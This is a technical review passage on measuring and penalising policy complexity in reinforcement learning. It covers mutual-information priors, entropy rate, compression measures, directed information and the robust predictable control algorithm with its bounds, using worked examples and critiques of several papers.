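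Suppose there are two equally likely states, the action that matches the state earns a reward of 1, the other action earns 0, and β = 2. By symmetry, p(a) is one half for each action. The matching action gets a weight of e² ≈ 7.39 and the other gets 1, so the agent chooses the matching action 7.39/8.39 ≈ 88% of the time. Its actions have an entropy of 1 bit overall and 0.53 bits once the state is known, so it uses 0.47 bits of information about the state.

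At β = 2, the penalty is 0.35 of reward per bit. The agent earns 0.88 and has a penalty of 0.16, for a net of 0.72. Matching every time would earn 1 with a penalty of 0.35, for a net of 0.65, while ignoring the state would earn 0.5 with no penalty.

The two priors give the same policy in this example, but different policies when most actions are useless. If the agent also has 98 actions that never earn anything, the uniform-prior agent matches only 7% of the time at β = 2, because the 99 wrong actions together outweigh the right one. A learned prior gives the useless actions no probability, so the agent still matches 88% of the time. *Soft Q-Learning with Mutual-Information Regularization* (Grau-Moya, Leibfried and Vrancx, 2019) argues for learning the prior because entropy regularisation encourages a policy to put probability on all actions, which may be undesirable when some matter much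 more than others.

### The reward–complexity curve

Repeating the two-state calculation for different values of β traces a curve of the highest reward available at each level of mutual information:

| β | Matches the state | Mutual information |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 50% | 0 bits |
| 1 | 73% | 0.16 bits |
| 2 | 88% | 0.47 bits |
| 4 | 98% | 0.87 bits |
| Unlimited | 100% | 1 bit |

The curve rises steeply and then flattens. The first 0.16 bits add 0.23 to the average reward, while the last 0.13 bits add only 0.02. At each point, the slope equals the penalty per bit of information, so the agent takes in information until the penalty for a little more would equal the reward it adds. The curve is an upper limit for all policies, and a badly trained policy can fall below it.

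If one state is more common than the other, a learned prior changes what the agent does. Suppose 80% of the ground is flat and 20% has kerbs, with the same rewards and β = 2. Starting from equal probabilities, the Blahut–Arimoto algorithm raises the prior probability of a low swing to 0.73, then 0.81, and eventually settles at 0.89. The resulting policy differs from the one with a uniform prior as follows:

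| | Uniform prior | Learned prior |
|---|---|---|
| Swings low on flat ground | 88% | 98% |
| Swings high at a kerb | 88% | 47% |
| Average reward | 0.88 | 0.88 |
| Mutual information | 0.32 bits | 0.19 bits |

With the learned prior, the robot earns the same reward using about 40% less information, but its mistakes are concentrated on kerbs, where it now makes the wrong swing more than half the time. If more than 88% of the ground were flat, the robot would never swing high. A designer who cares about rare hazards has to give them a large weight in the reward, because this penalty lowers the information used by making the robot neglect rare states.

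### When actions affect later states

In a longer task, the optimal rule keeps its form, but the discounted value of the next state is added to the immediate reward in the exponent. With a learned prior, unlike a fixed one, an algorithm can no longer solve the states one at a time, because the overall action frequencies depend on the policy in every state and on how often the agent visits each state, which also depends on the policy. Leibfried and Grau-Moya note that the standard proofs of convergence therefore do not carry over directly. They prove that the alternating steps converge for any fixed estimate of future value. For the full procedure, which also updates those estimates, their only evidence of convergence comes from experiments in small grid worlds.

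Tishby and Polani had earlier avoided part of the problem in *Information Theory of Decisions and Actions* by calculating p(a) as if all states were equally common. Their measure, the information-to-go, sums two terms over all future steps: the decision term log π(a|s)/p(a), and a term for how much the environment's response differs from what a prior over states would predict. They show that a one-step recursion can compute this total, just as the Bellman equation computes the value of a state from the values of the states that follow it.

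The prior also determines what happens when complexity is penalized very heavily. In Leibfried and Grau-Moya's grid world, an agent with a uniform prior then does only as well as acting at random, while an agent with a learned prior does as well as the best policy that ignores the state.

To improve exploration, Grau-Moya and colleagues applied the learned prior to neural networks and to video games with discrete actions, where it outperformed a method with a fixed prior. *Deep RL With Information Constrained Policies* (2020) points out that the group's algorithm reduces the weight of the information term during training, so the final policy need not be simple.

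Leibfried and Grau-Moya's MIRACLE algorithm for continuous actions keeps the structure of soft actor-critic and adds a network for p(a), which turns random noise into actions and is trained to make the actions in the replay pool likely. The actor maximises Q(s,a) − (1/β) log(π(a|s)/p(a)). In simulated robot tasks with ten random seeds each, MIRACLE consistently outperformed an otherwise identical version of soft actor-critic on the lower-dimensional robots. On the higher-dimensional ones, it did significantly better on Ant but did not always help. Leibfried and Grau-Moya explain that MIRACLE favours actions close to past ones, which may not be the best.

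Saanum and colleagues later compared the two algorithms on a different set of simulated tasks, with five seeds each, and found that soft actor-critic generally performed better when observations were free of noise. In both comparisons, the agents were tested on the same tasks they were trained on, so the returns don't show that a learned prior helps in new environments.

### Policy compression in people

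Psychologists have used the same mathematics to explain why people tend to repeat their actions. The exponent of the optimal rule is ln p(a) + β r(s,a), so an action that the agent takes often has an advantage in every state. On the ground that is 80% flat, the first term favours the low swing by 2.1, and at a kerb the reward term adds only 2 to the exponent for the high swing. The robot therefore tends to repeat its usual action even after the state has changed, and this is the best available policy when the objective penalises the use of information.

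Lai and Gershman (2024) tested this prediction on 200 people online in *Human decision making balances reward maximization and policy compression*. Each block of trials used three images, and participants learned by trial and error which of three keys earned a point for each image. In the main test, each image appeared 30 times, and participants had 2 seconds to respond each time. In the control block, each image had its own winning key. In the other block, one key always won for all three images, and two of the images also had a second key that always won.

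A learner that follows the softmax rule would use two equally good keys equally often. Policy compression predicts a preference for the shared key, because it is used more often overall. Participants did prefer it, by 0.31 standard deviations for one image and 0.34 for the other. Compared with the control block, their policies had lower mutual information (by 0.20 standard deviations, p = 0.005) and earned more reward (by 0.89). The models without a complexity penalty can also reproduce the lower mutual information and higher reward, so the preference for the shared key is stronger evidence for policy compression.

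That preference has another possible explanation. Someone might try a key that had just won for a different image, find that it won again and stop looking. Two further tests are harder to explain this way:

- When one image appeared three times as often as the others, participants leaned towards its key on the other two images, where it was no better than the remaining wrong key. The effects were small, at 0.25 and 0.15 standard deviations.
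- When two images shared a winning key, cutting the response time from 2 seconds to 1 lowered both mutual information and reward by about 0.5 standard deviations. Participants also pressed the shared key more often for the third image, where a different key was better.

Human response times also cast doubt on treating randomness as something without penalty. Lai and Gershman assume in their model, based on earlier research, that people respond more slowly when their choice is more uncertain. Maximum-entropy learning instead rewards the agent for this uncertainty.

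Later work extends the theory to larger problems and to animals. With many possible actions, a person may consider only a few. Liu and Gershman (2025), in *Action subsampling supports policy compression in large action spaces*, calculate a separate reward–complexity curve for each set of actions a person might consider. With six equally likely states, each needing a different action, someone who considers only three actions can use at most log₂ 3 = 1.58 bits and be right at most half the time. In their experiment, people adjusted both the number of actions they considered and their policy complexity, and stayed close to the best achievable reward in a way that depended on the task. Liu, Gershman and Bari (2025) use the same framework to separate the mental effort of responding to context from the time it takes. *Policy complexity suppresses dopamine responses* applies the complexity measure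 log π(a|s)/p(a) to mice that turned a wheel to report which side of a screen showed a striped pattern.

### Shuffling an episode

Every measure described so far depends on how often each action occurs in each state, but not on when. Shuffling an episode's state–action pairs would leave their frequencies, and therefore the average complexity, unchanged. Discounting gives earlier steps more weight, but it does not make the measure sensitive to patterns in the sequence.

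Consider two robots on flat ground, where the state records only the terrain. One alternates its left and right legs, and the other picks a leg at random at each step. Both use each leg half the time, so both have zero complexity under either prior. But the alternating robot's entropy rate is zero, while the random robot's is 1 bit per step.

Adding the previous action to the state, as Haarnoja and colleagues did on the Minitaur, makes the comparison worse, because a steady walk then counts as more complex than random twitching. The alternating robot's action now depends entirely on the state, so its complexity is 1 bit per step, while the random robot's is still zero.

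The prior causes this problem because it gives an action the same probability whatever came before it. Tishby and Polani's general definition allows a prior over whole sequences of future states and actions, but they then used one with independent steps. Saanum and colleagues use sequence priors that drop this independence for actions and score each action by how well earlier actions predict it, so alternating actions add little complexity.

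## Measuring complexity over whole sequences

Some measures of whole sequences use only the agent's actions, while others also use the states it observed. The same behaviour can look random by one measure and perfectly predictable by another.

### Sixteen moves on a grid

Suppose an agent crosses a grid in sixteen moves, each of them up (U) or right (R). Saanum and colleagues contrast a path that alternates the two moves with one that goes up first and then right. Adding a path chosen by coin flips and one that only goes up gives four sequences:

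- Alternating: URURURURURURURUR
- Two blocks: UUUUUUUURRRRRRRR
- Coin flips: URRUUURURRRUURUR
- Always up: UUUUUUUUUUUUUUUU

The first three contain eight of each move, so their move frequencies alone give an entropy of 1 bit per action. Sixteen coin flips usually split less evenly, so their entropy averages about 0.95 bits per flip.

Block entropy takes order into account. For blocks of k consecutive actions, it is

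H(k) = −Σ p(b) log₂ p(b)

where the sum runs over all possible blocks b. The only input is a record of actions. A program slides a window k actions wide along the record, counts the blocks and uses their frequencies as probabilities. The increase from one block length to the next, h(k) = H(k) − H(k−1), is the average uncertainty about an action for someone who knows the previous k − 1. In a record as short as sixteen moves, it is cleaner to count directly what follows each history.

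On the two-block path, for example, a move follows an up eight times. Seven of those moves are another up and one is a right, which gives an entropy of 0.54 bits. A right is always followed by another right, which gives 0. Averaged over the fifteen transitions, the uncertainty is 8/15 × 0.54 = 0.29 bits. The same calculation with other lengths of history gives these figures, in bits per action:

| Sequence | No history | 1 previous move | 4 previous moves | 8 previous moves |
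|---|---|---|---|---|
| Alternating | 1 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Two blocks | 1 | 0.29 | 0.30 | 0 |
| Coin flips | 1 | 0.97 | 0.17 | 0 |
| Always up | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |

One previous move is enough to distinguish the alternating path from the coin flips. The two-block path stays between 0.2 and 0.3 until the history covers eight moves, because only a run of eight ups marks the point where the agent turns.

With four previous moves, this run of coin flips scores lower than the two-block path because there is too little data. Sixteen moves contain only twelve examples of four moves followed by a fifth, spread over sixteen possible histories, and a history that occurs only once always appears to determine the next move. Other runs of coin flips average about 0.3 bits with four previous moves, although the true value is 1 bit whatever the history. With eight previous moves, the table's scores are useless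 for ranking.

### Entropy rate and excess entropy

The entropy rate is the value that h(k) approaches as the history grows without limit:

h = lim h(k) as k → ∞

This measure describes an ongoing process, so suppose that each agent repeats its pattern indefinitely and the coin-flipper keeps flipping. With no history, the two-block cycle and the coin both have 1 bit per action. Conditioning on one previous move lowers the cycle's figure to 0.54, four moves lower it to 0.45, and eight lower it to 0, while the coin stays at 1 bit. The 0.54 is higher than the 0.29 in the table because the cycle also has to switch back from right to up.

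Crutchfield and Feldman (2001), in *Regularities Unseen, Randomness Observed*, show that h(k) never rises as the blocks get longer, so a short history can only make a process seem more random than it is. They assume an observer who can estimate block probabilities to any accuracy. Real records add an error in the opposite direction, as the coin flips showed, so choosing a history length means balancing the two errors. They also show that H(k)/k, a cruder estimate, converges more slowly than h(k). For the two-block cycle, H(16)/16 is still 0.25 when h(16) is 0.

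The alternating path and the two-block cycle both have an entropy rate of 0, although an observer needs a much longer memory to predict the second. Excess entropy measures this difference. It adds up how far each short-history estimate lies above the entropy rate:

E = Σ [h(k) − h], over k = 1, 2, 3, …

The total equals the mutual information between the process's entire past and entire future. For any pattern that repeats every p steps, it is log₂ p, the number of bits needed to identify the current position in the cycle. So the alternating path has an excess entropy of 1 bit and the two-block cycle has 4. Always going up has 0, and so does flipping a coin, since past flips don't help predict future ones. *The Organization of Intrinsic Computation* (2008) calls excess entropy "the cost of amnesia", because an observer who loses track of the process must relearn that much information.

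Estimating excess entropy requires a record long enough for h(k) to level off. The usual estimate is H(k) − k·h(k). Crutchfield and Feldman prove that this is never too high when the block probabilities are exact. However, excess entropy cannot distinguish between cycles of equal length. For example, the repeating patterns 11000 and 10101 both have an excess entropy of 2.32 bits, but an observer needs 2.4 symbols on average to find the current position in the first and 3.2 in the second. Crutchfield and Feldman therefore introduce the transient information, which weights each term h(k) − h by k and gives these two patterns different values.

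A designer who wants simple behaviour has to decide whether needing memory makes behaviour less simple. A penalty on the entropy rate alone would be the same for a two-step gait and a routine that repeats every thousand steps. If the designer penalised only excess entropy, acting on coin flips would incur no more penalty than standing still.

### Compressed length and the shortest program

A Lempel–Ziv compressor does not require anyone to choose a history length. It works through a sequence and replaces any stretch that has occurred before with a reference to the earlier copy. In the pseudocode that Saanum and colleagues give for one such program, LZ4, each output has three parts: the distance back to the copy, its length and the next symbol. If a copy may overlap the text it is producing, the four paths break into these phrases:

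- Alternating: U, R, URURURURURURUR
- Two blocks: U, UUUUUUUR, RRRRRRR
- Coin flips: U, R, RU, UUR, URRR, UURUR
- Always up: U, UUUUUUUUUUUUUUU

The alternating and two-block paths both take three phrases, although conditioning on the previous move separated them clearly. Coin flips take six, and always going up takes two. Saanum and colleagues measure how much a single action adds to complexity by compressing the recent actions with and without it and taking the difference in length. They use this difference as a training penalty.

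With a suitable Lempel–Ziv method, the compressed length per action approaches the entropy rate as the record grows. *Directed Information* (Tsur, Sabag and colleagues, 2026) lists such a method among the provably consistent estimators. A trained neural network can also estimate the entropy rate. If it assigns probability φ to each action given the earlier ones, the average of −log₂ φ on fresh data is the entropy rate plus a KL divergence that measures the network's errors. Both estimates depend on which patterns the compressor or network can detect.

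Kolmogorov complexity, the length K(x) of the shortest program that prints a sequence x, removes this dependence. However, no algorithm can compute it for every sequence. If one could, a short program could go through all sequences in order, find the first with a complexity above a million bits, and print it. That program would be shorter than a million bits, which contradicts the sequence's complexity. The combined length of a compressed file and its decompressor gives an upper limit on K(x), but failing to compress a sequence never proves that it is complex.

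The choice of programming language can affect the measured complexity of a sixteen-move sequence more than the sequence itself does. At a million moves, describing the alternating path takes a fixed program plus about 20 bits to state its length, whereas nearly all runs of coin flips need about a million bits.

### Information between states and actions

None of these measures uses the states. To include them, write Sⁿ for the first n states and Aⁿ for the first n actions, where the agent observes each state before it acts. The mutual information between the whole sequences is

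I(Sⁿ; Aⁿ) = H(Aⁿ) − H(Aⁿ | Sⁿ)

One drawback is that actions also affect states. Suppose an agent ignores the state and chooses each move by flipping a coin, and the state records the agent's last move. Over sixteen steps, the mutual information is still 15 bits, because the first fifteen moves can be recovered from the states.

Directed information counts only what runs from states to actions:

I(Sⁿ → Aⁿ) = Σ I(Sⁱ; Aᵢ | Aⁱ⁻¹), over i = 1 to n

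Each term is the information that the states so far provide about the current action, beyond what earlier actions already revealed. For the coin-flipper it is zero at every step. According to a conservation law that Tsur and colleagues trace to James Massey, mutual information is the sum of directed information and a matching flow from past actions to new states:

I(Sⁿ; Aⁿ) = I(Sⁿ → Aⁿ) + Σ I(Aⁱ⁻¹; Sᵢ | Sⁱ⁻¹)

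In this example, all 15 bits are in the second term. They give essentially the same example with unlabelled sequences.

Directed information also resolves the puzzle of the walking robot whose state includes its previous action. Steady alternation between legs had a complexity of 1 bit per step when measured one action at a time. Its directed information is at most 1 bit for the whole episode, because the state may determine which leg goes first, but past actions determine every action after that.

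If a sequence prior φ predicts each action from the earlier ones, the average of log π(a|s) − log φ(a|past) equals the directed information per step, plus a KL divergence if φ predicts imperfectly. Saanum and colleagues describe this average as an upper bound on the mutual information between states and actions. The bound holds for a prior over single actions but can fail for a prior over sequences. For example, the alternating robot has 1 bit of mutual information per step but an average penalty near zero.

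Transfer entropy is a version with limited memory, conditioning on a fixed number of past states and actions. *Transfer-Entropy-Regularized Markov Decision Processes* (2017) adds it to the control cost to penalize policies for using information about the state. Definitions differ in whether they include the current state. The original definition, as Tsur and colleagues give it, includes states only up to the previous time step. Under that definition, an agent that reacts instantly to unpredictable terrain would have a transfer entropy of zero, because earlier terrain doesn't help predict its current action.

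Estimating directed information requires paired records of states and actions, and far more data than estimating action entropy. The plug-in method counts joint histories and inserts their frequencies into the formula. Its estimate is positive even when no information flows. For example, the limiting distribution that Tsur and colleagues report implies an estimate of about 0.09 bits per action for an agent that ignores a two-valued state, given 1,000 steps, two possible actions and a memory of three steps. Context-tree weighting averages over many history lengths instead of using just one, but its storage grows exponentially with the longest history allowed. Both methods need a finite, preferably small, set of states and actions, so they can't be used on raw camera images.

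### Predictable from the past, or from the states

The entropy of an action sequence splits exactly into two parts:

H(Aⁿ) = I(Sⁿ → Aⁿ) + H(Aⁿ ‖ Sⁿ)

The last term is the causally conditioned entropy, Σ H(Aᵢ | Sⁱ, Aⁱ⁻¹), which sums the uncertainty that remains about each action once the earlier actions and all states so far are known. An agent's actions can therefore be hard to predict from the past either because the agent responds to unpredictable states or because it acts randomly.

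Suppose a robot lifts its foot high or low to match rubble whose height is effectively a coin flip. Its rule is simple and deterministic, but its actions have an entropy rate of 1 bit. Compare this robot with one that makes the wrong lift 10% of the time, and with an agent that alternates its moves but repeats the previous one 10% of the time:

| Behaviour | New bits per action, given past actions | From the states | From the agent's own randomness |
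|---|---|---|---|
| Matches the rubble | 1 | 1 | 0 |
| Matches the rubble 90% of the time | 1 | 0.53 | 0.47 |
| Alternates 90% of the time | 0.47 | 0 | 0.47 |
| Flips coins | 1 | 0 | 1 |

A predictor that uses only past actions cannot distinguish the robots on rubble from the coin-flipper. *Trajectory Entropy Reinforcement Learning for Predictable and Robust Control* (You, Wang and Liu, 2025) criticises such predictors for this reason, arguing that they make large errors because they ignore the states. The criticism is fair if the aim is to judge whether a policy responds consistently. But to find out whether a robot could keep walking after its sensors fail, the predictor should use only past actions, and the robots on rubble should score badly.

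Suppose a controller goes up for each 0 and right for each 1 in the binary digits of pi. These digits behave like coin flips in statistical tests, although nobody has proved that all blocks of the same length occur equally often. Block entropy and Lempel–Ziv compression would both give about 1 bit per action, even though a short program produces the whole sequence, as with the pseudorandom leg commands.

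For the pi controller, the result also depends on which records are averaged. If the controller starts from the first digit every time, all its episodes are identical. Sliding a window along one episode then gives 1 bit per action, but comparing the same time step across episodes gives 0. A sequence model that had memorised one episode would predict the next without error.

An onlooker may care more about where a robot goes than about its motor commands. Jarne Ornia, Delimpaltadakis and colleagues (2023), in *Predictable Reinforcement Learning Dynamics through Entropy Rate Minimization*, measure the entropy rate of the state trajectory. For a Markov decision process, this is the average, over the states the agent visits, of a local entropy:

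l(s) = −Σ P(s′|s) log P(s′|s)

Here P(s′|s) is the probability of moving from s to s′ under the policy, so the measure combines the agent's randomness with the environment's. Computing it requires a known or learned model of the transitions. Jarne Ornia and colleagues train with a substitute, the average entropy of the next state given both the current state and the chosen action. The two measures agree for deterministic policies. But for a policy that chooses between two moves by coin flip, on a grid where every move succeeds, the full measure is 1 bit per step and the substitute is 0. The researchers consider this useful in training because the substitute does not directly discourage exploration. It would be a poor way to assess a finished policy that still acts randomly.

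### Why deterministic policies score zero given the states

A deterministic policy gives one action probability 1 in each state, and log 1 = 0. Every term in the conditional entropy therefore vanishes:

H(A|S) = −Σ p(s) Σ π(a|s) log π(a|s) = 0

The entropy of an agent's actions given the states is zero for a thermostat, a lookup table with a thousand scattered entries and a deterministic chess program. Conditioning on the whole history of states does not change the result. This entropy measures how much an agent randomises, so minimising it exactly would give a designer no reason to prefer one deterministic policy over another.

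It also follows that a deterministic policy's mutual information with the state equals the entropy of its actions. Saanum and colleagues use this shortcut to report return per bit. They pool the rounded actions from 50 episodes and calculate the entropy of their frequencies. Pooling discards the order of the actions, so the entropy would be the same for the alternating path, the two-block path and the coin flips above.

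You and colleagues set out to minimise the entropy of the action sequence given the sequence of state representations, which are the outputs of a network that encodes each state. For a deterministic policy with a discrete set of actions, that quantity is zero from the start. What they actually compute is an upper bound,

−E Σ log q(aₜ | zₜ, zₜ₊₁, aₜ₋₁)

where q is a three-layer network and z is the state representation. The gap between the bound and the true entropy is a KL divergence that reflects the network's errors. For a deterministic policy, the bound therefore measures how hard the actions are for this particular network to predict. That can be a useful form of simplicity, but it depends on the network's size and training as much as on the policy. With continuous actions, moreover, entropy has no lower limit, so zero is no longer a natural end point.

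Another complication is that q receives the representations of both the current and next states. In a grid where every move succeeds, an agent's positions before and after a move reveal which move it made. If the representation keeps the position, q can identify every move, even those chosen by coin flip, so the trajectory entropy is zero. The causally conditioned entropy of coin-flip moves is still 1 bit per move, because it uses only the states the agent had observed when it acted.

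### Rounding, timing and file formats

Block counts and compressors need a finite set of symbols, but motors take continuous commands. *Quantifiers for randomness of chaotic pseudo random number generators* (2008) notes that a computer stores only finitely many floating-point values, so both methods can still be used in principle. In practice, unrounded commands almost never repeat. Every history would then count as unique, and a block count would give an uncertainty of zero. A Lempel–Ziv compressor would have almost no repeats to copy, so the same record would look random.

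So the experimenter has to round, and the choice of grid can change the measured complexity. Saanum and colleagues multiply commands between −1 and 1 by 100 and round down, which leaves about 200 levels. You and colleagues keep one decimal place, which leaves 21. If a command is equally likely to take any value, it carries 7.6 bits on the finer grid and 4.4 on the coarser one, while a constant command carries none on either. Even with only 200 levels, a single motor has 40,000 possible pairs of consecutive commands, which makes block counts impractical.

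Rounding can also create or remove apparent noise. If a motor command wavers by 0.004 around 0.305, rounding down to hundredths gives 0.30 every time. The same wavering around 0.300 produces a mixture of 0.29 and 0.30, which can take up to 1 bit per step to encode. Smooth rhythms can also be hard to compress. A gait that repeats every 10.3 steps lines up exactly with the recorded steps only once every ten cycles, or 103 steps, so a compressor that looks for exact repeats may miss much of a pattern that a neural network would learn easily.

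Complexity measured in bits per action depends on the length of the time step. Suppose a robot flips a coin once a second and holds the resulting action until the next flip. Recorded once a second, it produces 1 bit per action. Recorded ten times a second, the same behaviour produces 0.1 bits per action for an observer who knows when the flips occur. The rate is 1 bit per second in both cases. If the robot instead added fresh noise at every step, a faster controller would produce more bits per second.

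Action repeat, which makes the agent hold each chosen action for several steps, has a similar effect. Episodes in the DeepMind Control Suite, a standard set of simulated robot tasks, last 1,000 steps. With an action repeat of 4, the agent makes 250 decisions, and if the record includes every step, three quarters of its actions are copies. On the walker-running task, Saanum and colleagues used a repeat of 2 for most agents but 4 for the one with a learned sequence prior. That agent made half as many decisions per episode, so the ratio of its bits to another agent's is twice as large when measured per decision as when measured per episode.

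Compressors have a fixed overhead that dominates short records. In the sixteen-move example, each phrase needs 4 bits for the distance, 4 for the length and 1 for the next symbol. The alternating path takes 27 bits and the coin flips take 54, whereas listing the moves takes 16. Over 1,600 moves, the distance and length need 11 bits each instead of 4, but the alternating path still has three phrases and takes only 69 bits. Real compressors also write whole bytes, so one extra action tends to add either nothing or several bytes to the measured size.

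The file format also adds to the compressed size. To compare trained agents, You and colleagues saved trajectories as numerical array files and compressed them with bzip2, a general-purpose compressor. The files contained states as well as actions, so smoother changes in state would reduce the file size even if the actions were no more regular. One way to isolate the effect of order is to compress a shuffled copy of the same action record and compare the two sizes. The shuffled copy has the same action frequencies, rounding and file format, so most of any difference in size comes from patterns over time.

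## Training agents to rely on predictable observations

An agent can limit the information it takes in as well as what it does. On a staircase of alternating low and high steps, a robot that knows the height of the current step hardly needs to look at the next one. Robust predictable control (RPC), an algorithm Eysenbach and colleagues introduced in 2021, trains agents to use this kind of predictability. It caps the number of bits the agent takes from its observations, counting only bits the agent could not have predicted.

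### Encoder, model and policy

RPC trains three small networks together:

- The encoder φ(z|s) turns the current state s into a representation z, a list of 50 numbers in most of the experiments. It outputs a bell curve for each number and draws z at random from these curves.
- The latent model m(z′|z,a) predicts the next representation from the current one and the action, also as a set of bell curves.
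- The policy π(a|z) chooses an action from the representation alone.

Earlier methods, known as variational information bottlenecks, also had an encoder and a policy. They penalised the agent for any difference between the encoder's output and a fixed bell curve, which was the same at every step. RPC replaces the fixed curve with the model's prediction, so the cost of a step is

c = log φ(z′|s′) − log m(z′|z,a)

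On average, this is the KL divergence from the model's prediction to the encoder's output. The agent maximises its return subject to a cap C on the discounted sum of these terms. At γ = 0.99, a constant 0.3 bits per observation adds up to 30 bits per episode.

Eysenbach and colleagues describe the second term as a refund for bits that the agent already predicted. On the staircase, each step's height takes 1 bit to encode without a model. If the alternation holds 90% of the time, an agent with a good model needs 0.15 bits for an expected step, a refund of 0.85, and 3.32 bits when the pattern breaks. The average is 0.47 bits per step, so prediction saves about half the bits.

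The agent can reduce the number of bits it uses in two ways. First, its encoder can make its output less precise. For example, if the model predicts one of the 50 numbers with the right mean and a standard deviation of 1, encoding that number with a standard deviation of 0.1, the smallest the implementation allows, takes 2.6 bits. A standard deviation of 0.5 takes only 0.46. Second, the agent can head for states where the model predicts well, since the reward includes a penalty for the bits used.

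RPC is built on soft actor-critic. At each update, the algorithm does the following:

1. It draws stored transitions from the replay pool, computes the cost c of each one and subtracts λc from the reward, where λ is the price per bit.
2. It moves the critics towards the penalised return. The critics see the full state, since only the policy has to be simple.
3. It adjusts the encoder, model and policy together to increase Q + λ(log m − log φ). The model therefore learns to predict the representations, and the encoder learns to produce predictable ones.
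4. It raises λ if the average cost exceeds the cap and lowers it otherwise. The price starts at one millionth, so information is almost free at first.

When the information penalty has a weight of 1, the best encoder gives each representation a probability proportional to m(z|previous z and a) exp(Q(s,z)). This has the same form as the optimal rule for a single decision, with the model's prediction replacing the overall action frequencies. In a state where every representation leads to the same return, the best encoder's distribution matches the model's prediction, so the agent gets no information from the observation.

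### What the cap limits

Eysenbach and colleagues derive the penalty as an upper bound on the mutual information between the whole sequence of states and the whole sequence of representations. *Maximum Total Correlation Reinforcement Learning* (You et al., 2025) argues that this bound can fail, because later states may reveal which representations the agent sampled earlier.

The coin-flipping agent whose state records its last move is an example. If its encoder ignores the state and draws each representation from the model's prediction, and the representation determines the move, then the penalty is zero at every step. But each new state records a move and therefore reveals part of an earlier representation, so the sequences of states and representations share about 1 bit per step.

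The cost does bound the directed information from states to representations, given the past actions:

Σ I(Sᵗ; Zₜ | Zᵗ⁻¹, Aᵗ⁻¹), over all steps t

This is arguably a better target because it excludes the effect of the agent's own actions on the states. The objection therefore affects the derivation more than the algorithm.

You et al. instead derive RPC from total correlation, the number of bits saved by encoding a whole trajectory together rather than each item separately. Their algorithm, MTC, predicts each representation from up to eight steps of history, while RPC uses one. MTC also rewards predictable actions, but this term has a relative weight of one millionth in the main experiments, so MTC is close to RPC with a longer history.

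### How compressed agents behave

Eysenbach and colleagues compared RPC with other bottleneck methods on four simulated control tasks and two tasks with camera images. RPC achieved a higher return at the same bitrate on almost all of them. On the Walker task, at 0.3 bits per observation, RPC's return was 3,562. The return was 1,978 for a bottleneck with a recurrent network, which can remember earlier observations, and about 530 for the standard bottlenecks.

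Part of this advantage comes from how each method counts bits. A standard bottleneck's fixed prior doesn't lower the bitrate for information that the agent could have predicted, so the same encoder would have a higher bitrate under a standard bottleneck than under RPC. At a measured 0.3 bits, the standard agent therefore has to discard information that the RPC agent can keep.

Bottlenecks with a fixed prior can also reduce performance in newer systems. *Compact Robot Policies Need Fine-Grained Visual Representations* (2026) tested two kinds of bottleneck on LIBERO, a set of simulated manipulation tasks. Adding a KL penalty to each vector describing the camera image lowered the success rate. Limiting the policy to a few vectors, chosen according to the robot's instructions, raised average success from 83.2% to 97.0%. The KL penalty used a fixed prior, so its result is not evidence against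 RPC's predicted prior.

A cap on bits changed how agents behaved in two driving simulations and a walking task. In the first simulation, agents could overtake by moving into the oncoming lane. Those with lower bitrates overtook less, presumably because overtaking requires precise information about the other cars. In the second, the agent had to stay in its lane, and the reward strongly favoured speed. The agent used more bits when it was within 15 metres of another car, and a compressed agent kept more than 30 metres away. In the walking task, the agent needed many more bits each time a foot touched the ground, so compressed agents took longer strides.

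The representations also became sparser. On HalfCheetah, an uncompressed policy used all 50 numbers in the representation, a policy with a bitrate of 10 used ten, and one with a bitrate of 0.3 used two.

Eysenbach and colleagues acknowledge that policies that use few bits will often earn less reward on the training task, and they consider this limitation probably unavoidable. In a reimplementation by You and colleagues, RPC scored below soft actor-critic on six of eight tasks.

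### Missing observations and altered bodies

To test robustness, Eysenbach and colleagues dropped observations at random on HalfCheetah and Walker, up to the point where the agents received none. RPC filled each gap with its model's prediction. No agent had trained with missing observations. All the agents performed about equally well with complete observations, but RPC got more reward when many were missing. The other agents also had predictive models to fill the gaps, so the advantage probably comes from training the policy and model together.

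Compressed policies coped better than an uncompressed one when the Ant robot was made heavier or its surroundings more slippery. These changes were much larger than in earlier studies, because standard reinforcement learning already coped with smaller ones. The results therefore support compression when changes are severe, but when they are mild, the uncompressed agent's higher training return may matter more.

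In another test, an adversary altered the Ant's state or its observations to make it perform badly. Policies that used fewer bits earned more reward. When the adversary altered the state, agents using 3 or more bits flipped over, while those using fewer stayed upright.

RPC's representations can also serve as reusable behaviours. Eysenbach and colleagues trained an agent to push an object to various positions, using a representation of only three numbers. The new tasks were pushing an object around a wall, pressing a button and opening a drawer. For each one, a search procedure picked one or two representations. Starting from each representation, the agent followed the model's predictions for 75 or 100 steps without new observations. This approach learned faster than soft actor-critic trained from scratch, although soft actor-critic eventually overtook it. The agent searches again on every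 new task, so the experiment measures how quickly it can learn, not how well it generalises without further training.

### A bound on the loss from not looking

An agent whose observations are entirely predictable loses nothing by ignoring them. Eysenbach and colleagues extend this to agents that use a few bits. They compare the normal agent with an open-loop version that takes every representation from the model, and prove that the open-loop version's return is lower by at most

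R_max · √(C/2)

Here R_max is the highest possible return and C is in nats (one bit is about 0.69 nats). In the proof, the KL divergence between the two agents' trajectories is the sum of the information costs, and Pinsker's inequality then limits how much their returns can differ.

If C = 0.02, the open-loop agent loses at most 10% of R_max. At C = 2, the bound equals R_max and is useless. With γ = 0.99, C reaches 2 when the agent uses 0.02 nats (about 0.03 bits) per step. The Walker agent used ten times as much, so its bound is more than three times R_max. The good results with missing observations are therefore much better than the bound guarantees.

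### The generalisation lemma

Eysenbach and colleagues also state a lemma about new environments. They treat a random environment as a mixture of deterministic ones, each specified by a seed of b random bits. According to the lemma, the probability that a policy's return in one of these differs from its average return by more than ε is at most

(C + 1) / (2bε² − 1)

They present this as a direct application of a theorem by Bassily, Moran and colleagues (2017) in *Learners that Use Little Information*. The theorem has the same form,

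P( |training error − true error| > ε ) < (d + 1) / (2mε² − 1)

but the symbols stand for different things. In the theorem, m is the number of independent training examples, and d limits the mutual information between the training sample and the hypothesis that the algorithm learns from it. RPC limits the information that passes from states to representations while the agent is running. Nothing in its objective limits how much the network's weights reveal about the training environments.

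An example shows that the lemma is false as stated. Suppose the seed has 1,000 bits, and the first one decides whether a prize worth 1 is on the left or the right. A policy that always goes left takes no information from its observations, so C = 0. With ε = 0.4, the lemma implies that the chance of the policy's return differing from the average by more than 0.4 is at most 1/319, or 0.3%. But the policy earns 1 in half of the environments and 0 in the rest, so its return always differs from the average by 0.5.

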